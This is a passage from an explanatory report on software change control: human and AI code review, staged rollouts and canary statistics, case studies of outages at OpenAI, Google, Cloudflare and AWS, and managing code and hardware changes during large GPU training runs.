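Requiring two reviewers for each change to the 335 systems is also expensive, but the company can predict the cost. If each system changes ten times a week, the second reviewer adds about 2,200 hours of work a week, or 56 full-time jobs. That may be cheap for a company of Amazon's size if it prevents one serious outage of its online store.

The 90 days would have ended around June 2026. Amazon doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it dropped the rule, extended it or made it permanent, and no comparison of outages before and after seems to be available. Even a sharp fall in outages would have been weak evidence that the rule worked, because Amazon reportedly adopted it after an unusually bad period, and outages often fall after such a period without any intervention.

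In the wiki incident, another reviewer who consulted the same page might well have approved the same mistake, while one who had recently worked on the system might have known the page was wrong. The reviewer's knowledge of the system would have mattered more than the number of reviewers. Correcting the wiki would also have helped every later reader, human or AI.

### AI as the reviewer

Since AI created much of the extra work for reviewers, an obvious answer is to have AI review the changes too. A model can read 30,000 changes a day without getting bored and comment within minutes.

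Models were already useful for reviewing code in 2024. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code that another model had written. It caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code, but it also reported some problems that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms. The tasks were mostly self-contained, which favours an AI reviewer, but today's models are far more capable than the one in that study.

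When a company makes thousands of changes a day, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false warnings. Suppose that 1.6% of 30,000 daily changes are faulty, which is the share of changes that led to incidents in the FCA's review. Suppose also that an AI reviewer flags 80% of the faulty changes and 5% of the sound ones (both rates are invented for illustration). Each day the reviewer would raise 384 correct warnings and 1,476 false ones, so only about one in five would be real. If engineers learned to dismiss the warnings, the company could repeat OANDA's mistake of ignoring a test that had caught the bug.

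Used well, however, the same reviewer would reduce the number of changes people need to examine from 30,000 a day to 1,860. At 40 minutes each, that would take 155 full-time reviewers instead of 2,500. But no person would look at 96 of the faulty changes made each day, and a company would need other ways to catch those or limit the damage.

An AI reviewer also depends heavily on the information it has. In the driver upgrade, the whole edit is one version number. From that line alone, a model can check that the version exists and is compatible with the listed hardware, but it can't tell that a training run needs three more days or that the upgrade controller is set not to wait for it. With access to the job schedule, the controller's settings and records of past failures, the model could spot the conflict faster than a person. But it would then rely on those records, and as the Amazon engineer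 found, a model can confidently give advice based on an outdated page.

People must also be willing to act on the comments. In an eye-tracking study from the University of California, Berkeley, which DORA published in 2025, student programmers gave an AI assistant nearly 19% of their visual attention during mechanical tasks. When interpreting a cryptic piece of code, they gave the assistant less than 1% and sometimes ignored correct suggestions. Professionals may behave differently from students doing short tasks, but much of a reviewer's work is interpreting unfamiliar code.

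The more basic problem is that the author and the reviewer may have the same blind spots. This problem predates language models. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, apparently because people found the same parts of the problem difficult.

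Language models seem to have a similar weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The questions weren't about code review, but models trained on similar data could plausibly misread the same code in the same way. Two copies of the same model are presumably even more likely to do so.

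Review removes fewer faults when reviewers share the author's misunderstandings. Suppose an author makes 1,000 faults and a reviewer misses 20% of them, independently of what made the author go wrong. Then 200 faults remain, and a second, equally good and independent reviewer reduces them to 40. Now suppose that half of the original faults come from a misunderstanding that the author and both reviewers share, so neither reviewer catches them. One reviewer leaves 600 faults, and adding the second leaves 520. Adding ten more copies of the same reviewer could never reduce the total below 500.

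The arresting-gear crews on aircraft carriers avoided some of this by having separate teams set each engine. A software company can try to make its reviewers similarly independent by using a model from another developer, giving the reviewer the original requirements instead of the author's explanation, or asking it to look for one kind of fault, such as lost data. A later model may also help. A newer version of Claude found a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when the code was reviewed again. None of these measures guarantees independence, and a company can measure it only by collecting faults that reached production and checking which reviewers would have caught them.

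Human reviewers are worth keeping where they have information the models lack. An engineer may remember the last failed upgrade, or know that a customer depends on an undocumented feature, and this may not be written down anywhere. If people stop reading changes altogether, they will gradually lose this knowledge. Bacchelli and Bird found that spreading knowledge was one of the main benefits of review. A company may notice the loss only during an outage that its AI tools can't diagnose.

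AI authorship also creates a loophole in rules that require someone other than the author to approve a change. An engineer could ask a model for a change, count the model as the author and approve the result alone. The company's records would list an author and a reviewer, but only one person would have been involved. The company can close this loophole by treating whoever requested the change as its author and requiring a different person to approve the most important changes. An AI reviewer may find more bugs than that person would, but it is a poor check on the engineer's intentions if the same engineer controls its instructions.

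## Automated checks, staged rollout and rollback

Human and AI reviewers both miss some faulty changes, so many companies also send changes through an automated pipeline that tests them, releases them to a few machines first, and undoes them if measurements get worse. A staged rollout can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. But it helps only with changes that go through it, and several large outages since 2024 began with settings or data that reached every machine within seconds or minutes.

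### From test to rollback

The pipeline first runs the new code on inputs for which engineers already know the right result. Policy checks then compare the change with the company's rules, because code can pass every test and still be dangerous. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, calls its collection of such rules the Codex. One rule bans `.unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts. This command in the Rust programming language can crash a program instead of handling an error. AI reviewers flag code that may break a rule, and a person must then examine it.

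After these checks, the change goes to a small group of machines. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for thousands of services. Many changes go first to a test tier that receives copies of real traffic, and then to a canary, which may be a few production machines or one small region. The pipeline waits there for a set period, called the bake time, because some faults appear only after hours of traffic.

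During the wait, the pipeline runs health checks. Each check combines a measurement, such as the share of requests that fail, with a limit and a list of the rollout stages where it applies. The limit can be a fixed number or a comparison with machines that still run the old version. Suppose failures normally rise from 0.3% of requests in the morning to 0.6% in the evening. A fixed limit of 0.5% would stop a harmless change every evening, but a comparison wouldn't, because failures rise on both groups of machines.

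If the checks pass, the pipeline releases the change to more machines, then waits and compares again. If a check fails, most of Meta's pipelines automatically restore the previous version on the updated machines, while some pause and call an engineer. Meta requires every code and configuration change to pass these checks before it spreads through production. Most service owners never change the default checks, so KL and colleagues found that improving the defaults did more good overall than helping teams write better checks.

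### How many requests a canary needs

A canary can reveal a fault only if some request triggers it. If the fault hits a share q of requests and the canary handles n requests, the chance that at least one of them hits the fault is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each request independently has probability q of triggering a fault, the chance that n requests all avoid it is (1 − q)^n. Suppose a fault hits one request in 10,000. A canary that handles 10,000 requests has a 63% chance of showing it, and one that handles 30,000 has a 95% chance. If the service receives 1,000 requests a second and the canary gets 1% of them, reaching 30,000 takes 50 minutes. Giving the canary 10% of the traffic would cut this to five minutes, but a severe fault would then hit ten times as many users at once.

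The formula assumes that requests trigger the fault independently, that the canary's requests resemble the rest of the traffic, and that q stays the same as the release widens. It also assumes that the fault shows immediately and that monitoring can detect it from a single case.

A single case is rarely enough, because healthy services produce errors too. If 0.1% of requests normally fail, 30,000 requests produce about 30 failures, give or take five or six by chance. Three more would not stand out. For the extra failures to reach three times the normal random variation, the canary would need about 900,000 requests, 30 times as many as the formula gives. For this reason, Meta lets service owners skip a check on the smallest canaries.

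*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) explains that the data an AI model receives may be changing while a new version is compared with the old one, and that the same shift may have corrupted the new version that engineers trained in response to it. A canary that only counts errors will also fail to detect that a model's answers have become worse.

### What these systems catch

The most detailed public results are old. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that watches rollouts on Microsoft's Azure cloud and stops the bad ones. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, so when machines began to fail, it was hard to tell which rollout was responsible. The system treats a fault as evidence against the updates that the machine received shortly before. If the same fault was already occurring before an update arrived, that counts in the update's favour.

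Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures early in the rollout of software such as operating systems and network agents. About 92% of its alarms were correct, and it stopped 99.2% of the suspicious rollouts before they reached full production. Li and colleagues report that it missed no bad rollouts (100% recall), but they counted a miss only when a bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so Gandalf could have missed smaller faults.

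Gandalf also monitored more than 1,200 regional releases of the services that manage Azure. It raised 39 alarms, 37 of them for real faults, and missed two other faults, so it caught about 95% of faults. Li and colleagues report 99.8%, which is probably the share of all releases in which Gandalf missed nothing. Catching 95% of faults is still excellent, and much better than anyone has shown for an approval board.

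Before Gandalf, Azure had relied on emails, approval from several parties and judgments based on experience. Gandalf cut fleet-wide deployment time by more than half. But engineers still had to trust it. In one case, Gandalf stopped an update after faults appeared in a different component. The team behind the update said from experience that the faults were unrelated, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and the team then found that the update had caused the faults.

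Some faults appear too late for a staged rollout to contain them. Most catastrophic problems on Azure showed up within an hour of a rollout, but Li and colleagues give an example that took more than 32 hours. Gandalf, which monitors Azure's rollouts, keeps analysing data for 30 days, but an update may be running everywhere by then. It can also trace a slow fault to the wrong update. One faulty update deleted an important folder without any immediate effect, and Gandalf attributed the resulting failure to a later update that tried to use the folder.

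Meta's more recent figures show that it cut its false-positive rate, apparently the share of failed checks that didn't indicate a real problem, from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. Two senior engineers who classified 500 failures got nearly the same result. Each false alarm delays or reverses a good change, and Meta's engineers stopped investigating failed checks when failures were frequent and mostly false alarms. Meta lets owners replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data to see which incidents it would have caught and how often it would have raised a false alarm. KL and colleagues write that the checks prevent "a significant number" of incidents a year, but they don't give the number or estimate how many faults get through.

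### OpenAI's test cluster was too small

On December 10, 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring service on a test cluster, where it worked as expected. The next afternoon, the same service brought down ChatGPT, the video generator Sora, and the interface other companies use to access OpenAI's models. Full recovery took more than four hours.

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* traces the failure to Kubernetes, the software that assigns programs to machines in OpenAI's clusters. Each cluster has a control plane, the servers that manage it. The new service made every machine send requests to the control plane, and the work needed to handle each request grew with the size of the cluster, so the total load grew roughly with the square of the number of machines. A cluster 50 times as large as the test cluster would have had about 2,500 times the load.

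The control planes failed in most of the large clusters. Programs depend on the control planes for DNS, the directory they use to find one another, but they kept running at first because each machine had a temporary copy of recent DNS entries that took about 20 minutes to expire. OpenAI applied the change to all its clusters in 29 minutes. Alerts went off at 3:13 pm, but the rollout continued until 3:20.

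OpenAI had tested the change, checked how much memory and processing power it needed, and monitored the health of its services during the rollout. But it hadn't measured the load on the control plane, and it didn't wait long enough between clusters. If it had updated one large cluster and waited an hour, the directory copies there would have expired and the damage would probably have stayed in that cluster.

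Rollback failed too, because engineers needed the control plane to remove the new service, and it was too overloaded to respond. They knew the cause by 3:16, but the first cluster didn't recover until 4:36. OpenAI promised staged rollouts for all infrastructure configuration, emergency access to the control plane, and tests that deliberately release bad changes to see whether its systems undo them.

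### Google staged the code but not the data

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report on its outage of June 12, 2025. The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorized and within its quota. On May 29, Google had added code for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. But the new code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change happened during the rollout. In the canary formula, q was zero, so no number of requests could have revealed the fault.

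On June 12, a policy update with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, and crashed again.

Google had released the code in stages and built an off switch for the new feature. But the code lacked proper error handling and a feature flag, a setting that turns on new code for selected projects or regions first. Google said a flag would have exposed the fault during staging. The company also did not release policy data in stages.

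The off switch worked fairly well. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished turning the feature off everywhere within 40. But recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes in one of the largest regions, because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. A recovery can therefore need to be staged as much as the original change does.

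### Cloudflare's two outages in three weeks

On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare was changing a database's access permissions in stages when the change caused a query to return duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The query produced a file for detecting automated visitors, and Cloudflare sent a new copy to its whole network every five minutes. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it could accept at most 200. When the duplicates pushed the file over that limit, the software crashed, and websites around the world showed error pages.

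The staged database update made the fault harder to diagnose. Only the updated part of the database produced bad files, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, and it kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack. After they installed an older copy of the file, most traffic returned to normal, about three hours after the first errors. Cloudflare had staged the database change but not the release of the resulting file, and nothing checked the file's size before it went out.

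On December 5, Cloudflare engineers were responding to a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They were gradually increasing how much of each request the company's firewall could inspect, so that it could block attacks. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they switched it off through a configuration system that reached every server within seconds. This second change triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Requests failed for customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, and the outage lasted 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

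The engineers had followed a written procedure, but nobody had ever used the off switch on that type of rule. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends such switches, because engineers need ways to change a system when it does something unexpected. That seems right, but a company should test an off switch as carefully as the feature it turns off.

A short canary release would have made Cloudflare's December outage far smaller. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident three minutes after the change. If Cloudflare had first applied the setting to 1% of servers and waited five minutes, about 0.28% of traffic would have failed for five minutes instead of 28% for 25 minutes, which is 500 times fewer failed requests. The only downside would have been that a tool nobody needed at the time was shut down slightly later.

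### AWS's automation acted on an outdated check

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* region, the outage of October 19 and 20, 2025, began in software, not with a new change by a person. The software keeps the directory entries for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program, the Planner, writes plans that list which servers should receive traffic. Three copies of another, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the system can survive the loss of one copy.

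An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one already in place. That night, one Enactor was unusually slow:

1. The slow Enactor checked its plan and began applying it.
2. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan and then started deleting old ones.
3. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan with its own.
4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the active one.

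This left DynamoDB's main directory entry for the region empty, and the automation couldn't repair it. Engineers restored the entry by hand, and DynamoDB recovered after almost three hours. Other services had problems until the following afternoon.

AWS had redundancy and a check for outdated plans, but it needed to repeat the check immediately before each update, or at least block the deletion of an active plan. A board's approval can go out of date in the same way if the system changes before engineers make the approved change.

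Healthy new machines then failed automated health checks because they entered service before their network settings had arrived. The system repeatedly removed working capacity and put it back until engineers disabled automatic failover. AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide and said it would limit how much capacity the health checks can remove. Such a limit works like a staged rollout for actions that software takes without human approval.

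### Why configuration and data skip the stages

Companies have often released code in stages but sent out settings and data almost instantly, sometimes for good reason. Cloudflare needs to update its bot detection quickly because attackers keep changing tactics, and Google wants its quotas to be the same everywhere. Engineers may also see changing a setting as less risky than changing code, although both affect how a program behaves. The driver upgrade is also made by editing a setting, but NVIDIA's controller limits the damage a bad upgrade can do by applying the change one node at a time.

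Other incidents also followed configuration changes. KL and colleagues cite Meta's six-hour global outage in October 2021, which followed a routine change to its main network. In May 2025, Google Cloud had problems for almost nine hours after a configuration change mistakenly disabled a feature flag (Google Cloud, 2025). On February 27, 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter shared by all Gemini models caused errors for nearly two hours (Google Cloud, 2026), so a fault in a shared safeguard can evidently disrupt every model that depends on it. Google rolled back the change, added capacity, and promised mandatory validation checkpoints in future rollouts.

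In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), engineers resolved 6.3% of incidents by undoing a configuration change and another 13.0% by correcting or adjusting configuration. Some of those adjustments only raised a limit to relieve a capacity shortage, so not all of these incidents began with a bad setting. Rollbacks of all kinds resolved 15.2% of incidents, so most needed another remedy.

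After its two outages, Cloudflare started a programme called Code Orange: Fail Small and announced its completion in spring 2026. The company built a tool, Snapstone, that packages settings and data so that teams can release them in stages with health checks and automatic rollback. Teams could stage configuration before, but each had to do a lot of work to set it up. Programs that receive an unreadable file now keep using the last good one where possible. If there is none, some let traffic through with reduced protection instead of blocking it.

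Cloudflare also began running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers and updating the copy for free customers first. In one week, the company started more than 50 releases of one such service, so staging doesn't have to slow delivery. However, free customers take more of the risk, and updating their copy first may not reveal faults in features that only paying customers use.

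Cloudflare says these measures would have prevented both outages, which is plausible but easy to say once the faults are known. An outage during the programme was a harder test. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how engineers automated the removal of internet addresses that customers had asked Cloudflare to stop handling. The new task was supposed to request only the addresses awaiting deletion, but because of a bug it received the full list and began deleting every address on it.

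Engineers had reviewed and tested the code, but the tests covered customer actions and missed what the task would do by itself. Nobody ran the code in the fifteen days between merge and release, so the wait revealed nothing. The task worked through the list gradually, so an engineer could stop it after about 25% of the addresses had gone offline.

Stopping the task didn't restore the deleted addresses. Customers could restore many of them through a control panel, but about 300 had also lost their settings. The outage lasted just over six hours. Restoring old code is much easier than restoring data the new code has deleted. Tuber and Trumic say Cloudflare will keep snapshots it can return to and add a circuit breaker that halts deletions if they happen too quickly or affect too many addresses.

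### Would an approval board have caught these faults?

A board can judge only what it sees, and most of these changes would have looked sensible on a request form.

| Outage | What a board would have seen | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | A reliability improvement that had passed its test | Low, unless a member knew how control-plane load grows |
| Google, June 2025: code | A region-by-region release with an off switch | Low; someone reading the code had a better chance |
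| Google, June 2025: data | Probably nothing | Almost none |
| AWS, October 2025 | No new change | None that night |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A staged change to improve database security | Low; the query that failed was in another system |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Switching off an internal tool by a written procedure | Low for the bug, better for the instant worldwide release |

The Google data probably wouldn't have reached a board because it was an automated quota update, according to an early Google statement reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. Cloudflare's December change resembles one of ITIL's pre-approved standard changes, so it might not have reached a board either. If a board had discussed it, someone might have asked why engineers were switching off a harmless tool during an emergency, which could have prevented the outage even if nobody on the board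 knew about the bug.

Specialists could have done more at the design stage. An expert in systems where several programs update the same record might have noticed that an Enactor's check could go out of date. An expert in Kubernetes might have asked OpenAI to measure the load on its largest cluster. Both would have needed time to study the design, and a board wouldn't have that time if it had to discuss dozens of requests in one meeting.

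The case for outside review is stronger when a pipeline can't try the change on a small scale. On August 20, 2026, scheduled work on fibre-optic cables reduced network capacity between Google's data centers in Oregon. Google Cloud (2026) reported that automatic rerouting failed and that many services had problems for more than two hours. Someone who knew how much spare capacity the remaining cables had could have checked the plan beforehand, much as shift supervisors did at the nuclear plants Bourrier studied. Google has since promised stricter safety checks and redundancy requirements before such work.

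A board could also set rules for whole classes of change instead of judging each one. For example, it could require that no setting or data file reach every machine at once unless a named engineer grants an exception. Such a rule would have covered Google's policy data and both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages without anyone having to predict the bugs. Engineers could build the rule into the pipeline, so routine changes wouldn't have to wait for a meeting.

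## Changes to training clusters

A staged rollout runs a new version on a few machines while the rest keep running the old one. This is difficult during a training run because all the machines share one calculation. In each step, the GPUs process different pieces of data and work out how the model's weights should change. They then add up their results over the network and apply the same combined update before starting the next step, so if one GPU stops, the others have to wait.

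A training run usually stops completely when it loses one machine, whereas a web service that loses one of 1,000 machines loses about 0.1% of its capacity. *MCCL* (2026), which describes software for communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the first failure would probably come within half an hour even if each GPU's network link lasted five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, and dividing that by 100,000 links gives about 26 minutes.

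Adding up results also means that one chip's miscalculation can alter the weights on every machine. A web server with the same fault might give some users wrong answers until someone replaced it, but in a training run, every later step builds on the damaged weights.

Engineers can undo even this by rolling back, provided they kept a checkpoint from before the error. But they lose all the training since that checkpoint, and most projects can't afford a second full-length run. *No Second Run* (2026), SII and Xinxu AI's account of training a 30-billion-parameter model, puts a frontier run at hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours over several months.

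### How often training runs stop

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a Meta training run on 16,384 GPUs stopped 466 times over 54 days. Of those stops, 47 were planned, for work such as firmware upgrades and changes to configuration or data. The other 419 were unplanned, and about 78% of them came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automation dealt with nearly all the unplanned stops, and people had to intervene significantly only three times.

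The 466 stops came 2.8 hours apart on average. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, present this as Meta's hardware failure rate, but planned changes and software bugs caused some of the stops.

Newer records come from larger and smaller clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions of a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, or 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight GPUs, the Llama 3 run had 3.8, so the rate has fallen by about 40%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a run on 6,144 GPUs by Reflection, a company that publishes its models' weights.

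| Run | GPUs | Average time between stops | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 2.8 hours | Over 90% |
| Wan and colleagues, three-month run | 9,600 | 12 hours | Up to 97% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 95 to 97% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 77% |

The last column is only a rough guide because the companies count lost time differently. Reflection, for example, got 77% by counting 1.7 days of other work on the cluster as lost time.

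At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. A restart takes up to ten minutes, which leaves eight for training, or 44% of the time. They propose dividing the GPUs into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group drops out and the others continue. This cuts the stall to three minutes and raises useful time to 80%. They checked the effect on the model's accuracy with only 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

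None of these records gives a change failure rate, because they rarely connect a crash to a recent change. The closest data come from ByteDance, where Wan and colleagues sorted one month of incidents by cause, covering three common symptoms on jobs with more than 2,000 GPUs. Engineers' own code caused 47 of the 92 incidents, and infrastructure caused the rest. Coding mistakes are evidently a large part of the problem, even on clusters where hardware fails frequently.

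### What a bad change costs

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, 16,384 GPUs cost $32,768 an hour. The cost of a bad change is therefore roughly

$32,768 × (hours of training discarded + hours idle).

| Event | Hours lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An update crashes the run | 3 | $98,000 |
| The same crash, with checkpoints every ten minutes and a ten-minute restart | 0.25 | $8,200 |
| Silent corruption of the weights, found after five days | 120 | $3.9 million |
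| The same corruption, found after six hours | 6 | $197,000 |

A crash destroys, on average, half the work done between two checkpoints, so frequent checkpoints reduce the loss. ByteDance can save a checkpoint at every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%. But frequent checkpoints do almost nothing about silent corruption, because every checkpoint saved after the error contains it. To recover, engineers have to notice the error quickly and still have a checkpoint from before it. A full checkpoint of Reflection's model took 7.7 terabytes during this run, so keeping one a day for a month would take about 230 terabytes.

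Restarts waste more training time than the downtime alone. In Reflection's run, the median restart took 9.7 minutes to complete its first step, but training took another 34 minutes to reach 90% of normal speed. The company puts the total at roughly an hour, which would cost up to $33,000 on the larger cluster. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before returning to full speed.

A trial on a small copy is cheap by comparison. Running an update on 64 GPUs for a day costs about $3,100. If 2% of updates carry a silent fault that would cost $3.9 million, and the trial catches half of them, it saves an average of $39,000 per update. If the faults would only crash the run and lose three hours, the average loss without a trial is about $2,000 per update, so a day-long trial costs more than it could save. An hour-long trial on the same GPUs costs $128 and would probably reveal most of those crashes.

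Small trials miss faults that depend on scale, as OpenAI's test cluster did in 2024. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up communication between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. A one-minute timeout would pass every small trial and then stop the full run from starting.

### Errors that don't stop the run

Silent data corruption is a hardware fault in which a chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error. In *Gemini* (2023), Google expected it to affect training every week or two, and Meta counted six such interruptions in the 54 days of the Llama 3 run. On a newer 32,000-GPU job, Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven machines. Some investigations took several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly become enormous.

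Engineers mostly monitor a training run through its loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors that should fall as training continues. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) paired healthy machines with faulty ones and found that corruption can escape notice if engineers monitor only the loss. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) proposes checking for suspicious parameter updates and recomputing the latest training step when one appears. The method worked well on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but it may miss rarer or subtler errors at frontier scale.

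When engineers at ByteDance know that a machine is faulty but not which one, they test the machines in two different groupings. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. Engineers first divide them into six groups of four consecutive numbers and run a reduced version of the job on each group. The group containing machines 12 to 15 fails. They then regroup the machines by the remainder when each number is divided by six, and the group with remainder one fails. Machine 13 is the only one in both failing groups. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty and that the fault recurs during the tests.

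Software changes can do the same kind of damage. *Plumbline* (2026) describes checks for training code that found 32 silent problems, at least 16 of them in runs that had passed ordinary tests of whether the model was learning. In one test, the software stored weights with too little precision to record small updates. In a step, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same, yet the loss looked normal. *TTrace* (2025) reproduced 11 known silent bugs in two widely used training libraries and found three more, which NVIDIA confirmed.

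One such bug forced Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, to start a training run over. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) lists a "subtle tensor parallelism bug" among the problems that published research usually omits. As jianyuh (2025) explains in *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note*, GPUs that each held part of the model had started from the same random numbers instead of different ones. The team noticed only after training on a trillion tokens (pieces of text), when the model was performing worse than expected. By then, the error had affected every checkpoint.

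The best defence against these bugs is a replay, which runs the old and new software on the same data and compares the numbers. When ByteDance installs new code, it sometimes reruns the last few training steps and checks that the loss matches exactly. Code that reorders arithmetic won't reproduce the loss exactly, so other tests allow a margin. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that speed up training systems, rejects a change if, at any step, the loss differs by 2% or more or the size of the gradient (the proposed change to the weights) differs by 15% or more.

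That benchmark also tests its own check, which has to pass a version known to be good and fail versions with the wrong learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) or no updates. Most companies could do the same. But the benchmark's replays cover only short stretches of training, up to 64 updates in one test, so they can't show that a model will still be learning well a month later.

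### Rolling maintenance at Meta

Meta updates its clusters with what it calls maintenance trains. The system takes a small group of servers out of service, installs every upgrade waiting for them, checks them, puts them back, and moves on to the next group. Installing the upgrades together reduces shutdowns, and working in small groups limits how many servers a bad upgrade can affect at once.

During a rollout, machines in the same job may have different firmware. Meta accepts this for the lower layers of software, which can take hours to install, but keeps the job's own software, including the CUDA library, identical on every machine. Mixing versions this way requires careful testing of which ones work together.

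Smaller groups tie up less spare capacity but interrupt the run more often. Suppose a run uses the whole cluster of 16,384 GPUs and loses an hour to a restart at each group's turn. Suppose getting through all the groups takes 45 days, Meta's target for a new operating system, and the spare machines needed to replace a group also cost $2 per GPU-hour.

| Share of servers in each group | Restarts | Cost of restarts | Cost of spare machines | Total |
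|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | $3.3 million | $0.35 million | $3.6 million |
| 3% | 33 | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | $2.2 million |
| 10% | 10 | $0.33 million | $3.5 million | $3.9 million |

With these numbers, groups of about 3% are cheapest. If a restart took only ten minutes, the best size would be just over 1%, and the total cost would fall to about $0.9 million. Faster restarts therefore also let a team do maintenance more gradually, in smaller groups.

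Testing a machine before it returns to service matters at least as much as the schedule. Reflection stress-tests the GPUs, processor and connections of every repaired or new machine for two to two and a half hours. For a machine with eight GPUs, the test uses about $40 of computing time. If a bad machine would set the run back an hour, the test pays for itself when it catches one bad machine in every 800 tested. According to a talk listed by @Scale, an engineering conference, Meta developed similar deep health checks with NVIDIA so that it could roll out critical upgrades continuously.

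Such tests are imperfect. Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool found only 70% of the faults when they looked for silent corruption. In another case, running the tool removed a setting that locked the GPUs' clock speed, which slowed the training run. Engineers should therefore check a machine's settings after running a diagnostic test.

Rolling maintenance can also be slow when a fix is urgent. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck et al., 2026) describes a network card that Meta designed for its general-purpose servers. Ordinary maintenance trains took about 60 days to bring new firmware to 90% of machines. A separate system that targeted the affected machines did it in under four weeks, partly because it could reach servers that the trains skipped when a neighbour was under repair.

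### Updating code during a run at ByteDance

ByteDance treats changes to the training code as a normal part of a run. Its engineers restarted jobs 9,582 times in three months to adjust code or data, and these restarts made up 17.3% of all recorded incidents. Its system, ByteRobust, speeds them up by keeping the machines and software environment and replacing only the code. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, this took 46 to 65 seconds, compared with 454 to 768 seconds for resubmitting the whole job.

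ByteRobust also schedules updates. An urgent bug fix stops the run immediately. Other updates wait for the next failure, which will stop the run anyway, or for a time limit such as 24 hours. If failures occur at random, every 2.8 hours on average, almost every update can be installed during one of these stops within a day. Waiting helps less on a more reliable cluster. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports an average of four days between hardware failures. At that rate, about 78% of updates would reach the 24-hour limit and need their own stop.

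Combining an update with a repair makes a repeat failure harder to diagnose, because the cause could be the new code, a replacement machine or the original fault. ByteRobust tries remedies in order. It tests and removes suspect machines, restarts, and then goes back to the older code. The run continues on the old version while the responsible team examines the new one.

Wan and colleagues report that two runs on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of their time on useful training. Engineers kept improving the code during the runs, which by the end used their GPUs 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficiently as at the start. A company that refuses all changes during a run gives up such gains. On the 16,384-GPU cluster, making training 1% faster with 60 days of work left would save about $470,000.

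New code also failed often. The two runs had 51 updates that needed a restart and 26 incidents that ByteRobust resolved by going back to older code. If each incident came from a different update, about half of the updates failed. The true share is probably lower, because the 51 may not include updates installed during a repair. Even so, DORA would class a team with such a failure rate as a low performer, while ByteDance lost little time because it could undo a bad update in about a minute. Undoing updates works only for faults with visible symptoms, so a bug like Hugging Face's could remain through every restart.

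### Freezing software for a run

Reflection started with the opposite policy. It treated the launch of a training run like a product release and planned to use one fixed version of the software until the run ended. Before the launch, engineers ran that exact version on fewer machines and compared its loss, speed and memory use with their estimates. A freeze makes failures easier to diagnose, because a crash in the third week can't come from code that someone added the day before.

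The software freeze did not last the whole run. The run crashed when the software's login credentials expired. Engineers had already written a fix, but it had missed the deadline for the frozen version, so they added it by hand. Later they deliberately stopped the run to install all their accumulated fixes, including better hardware detection and a different checkpoint schedule. The share of time spent on useful training rose from 73.2% to 92.3% for the last fifth of the steps.

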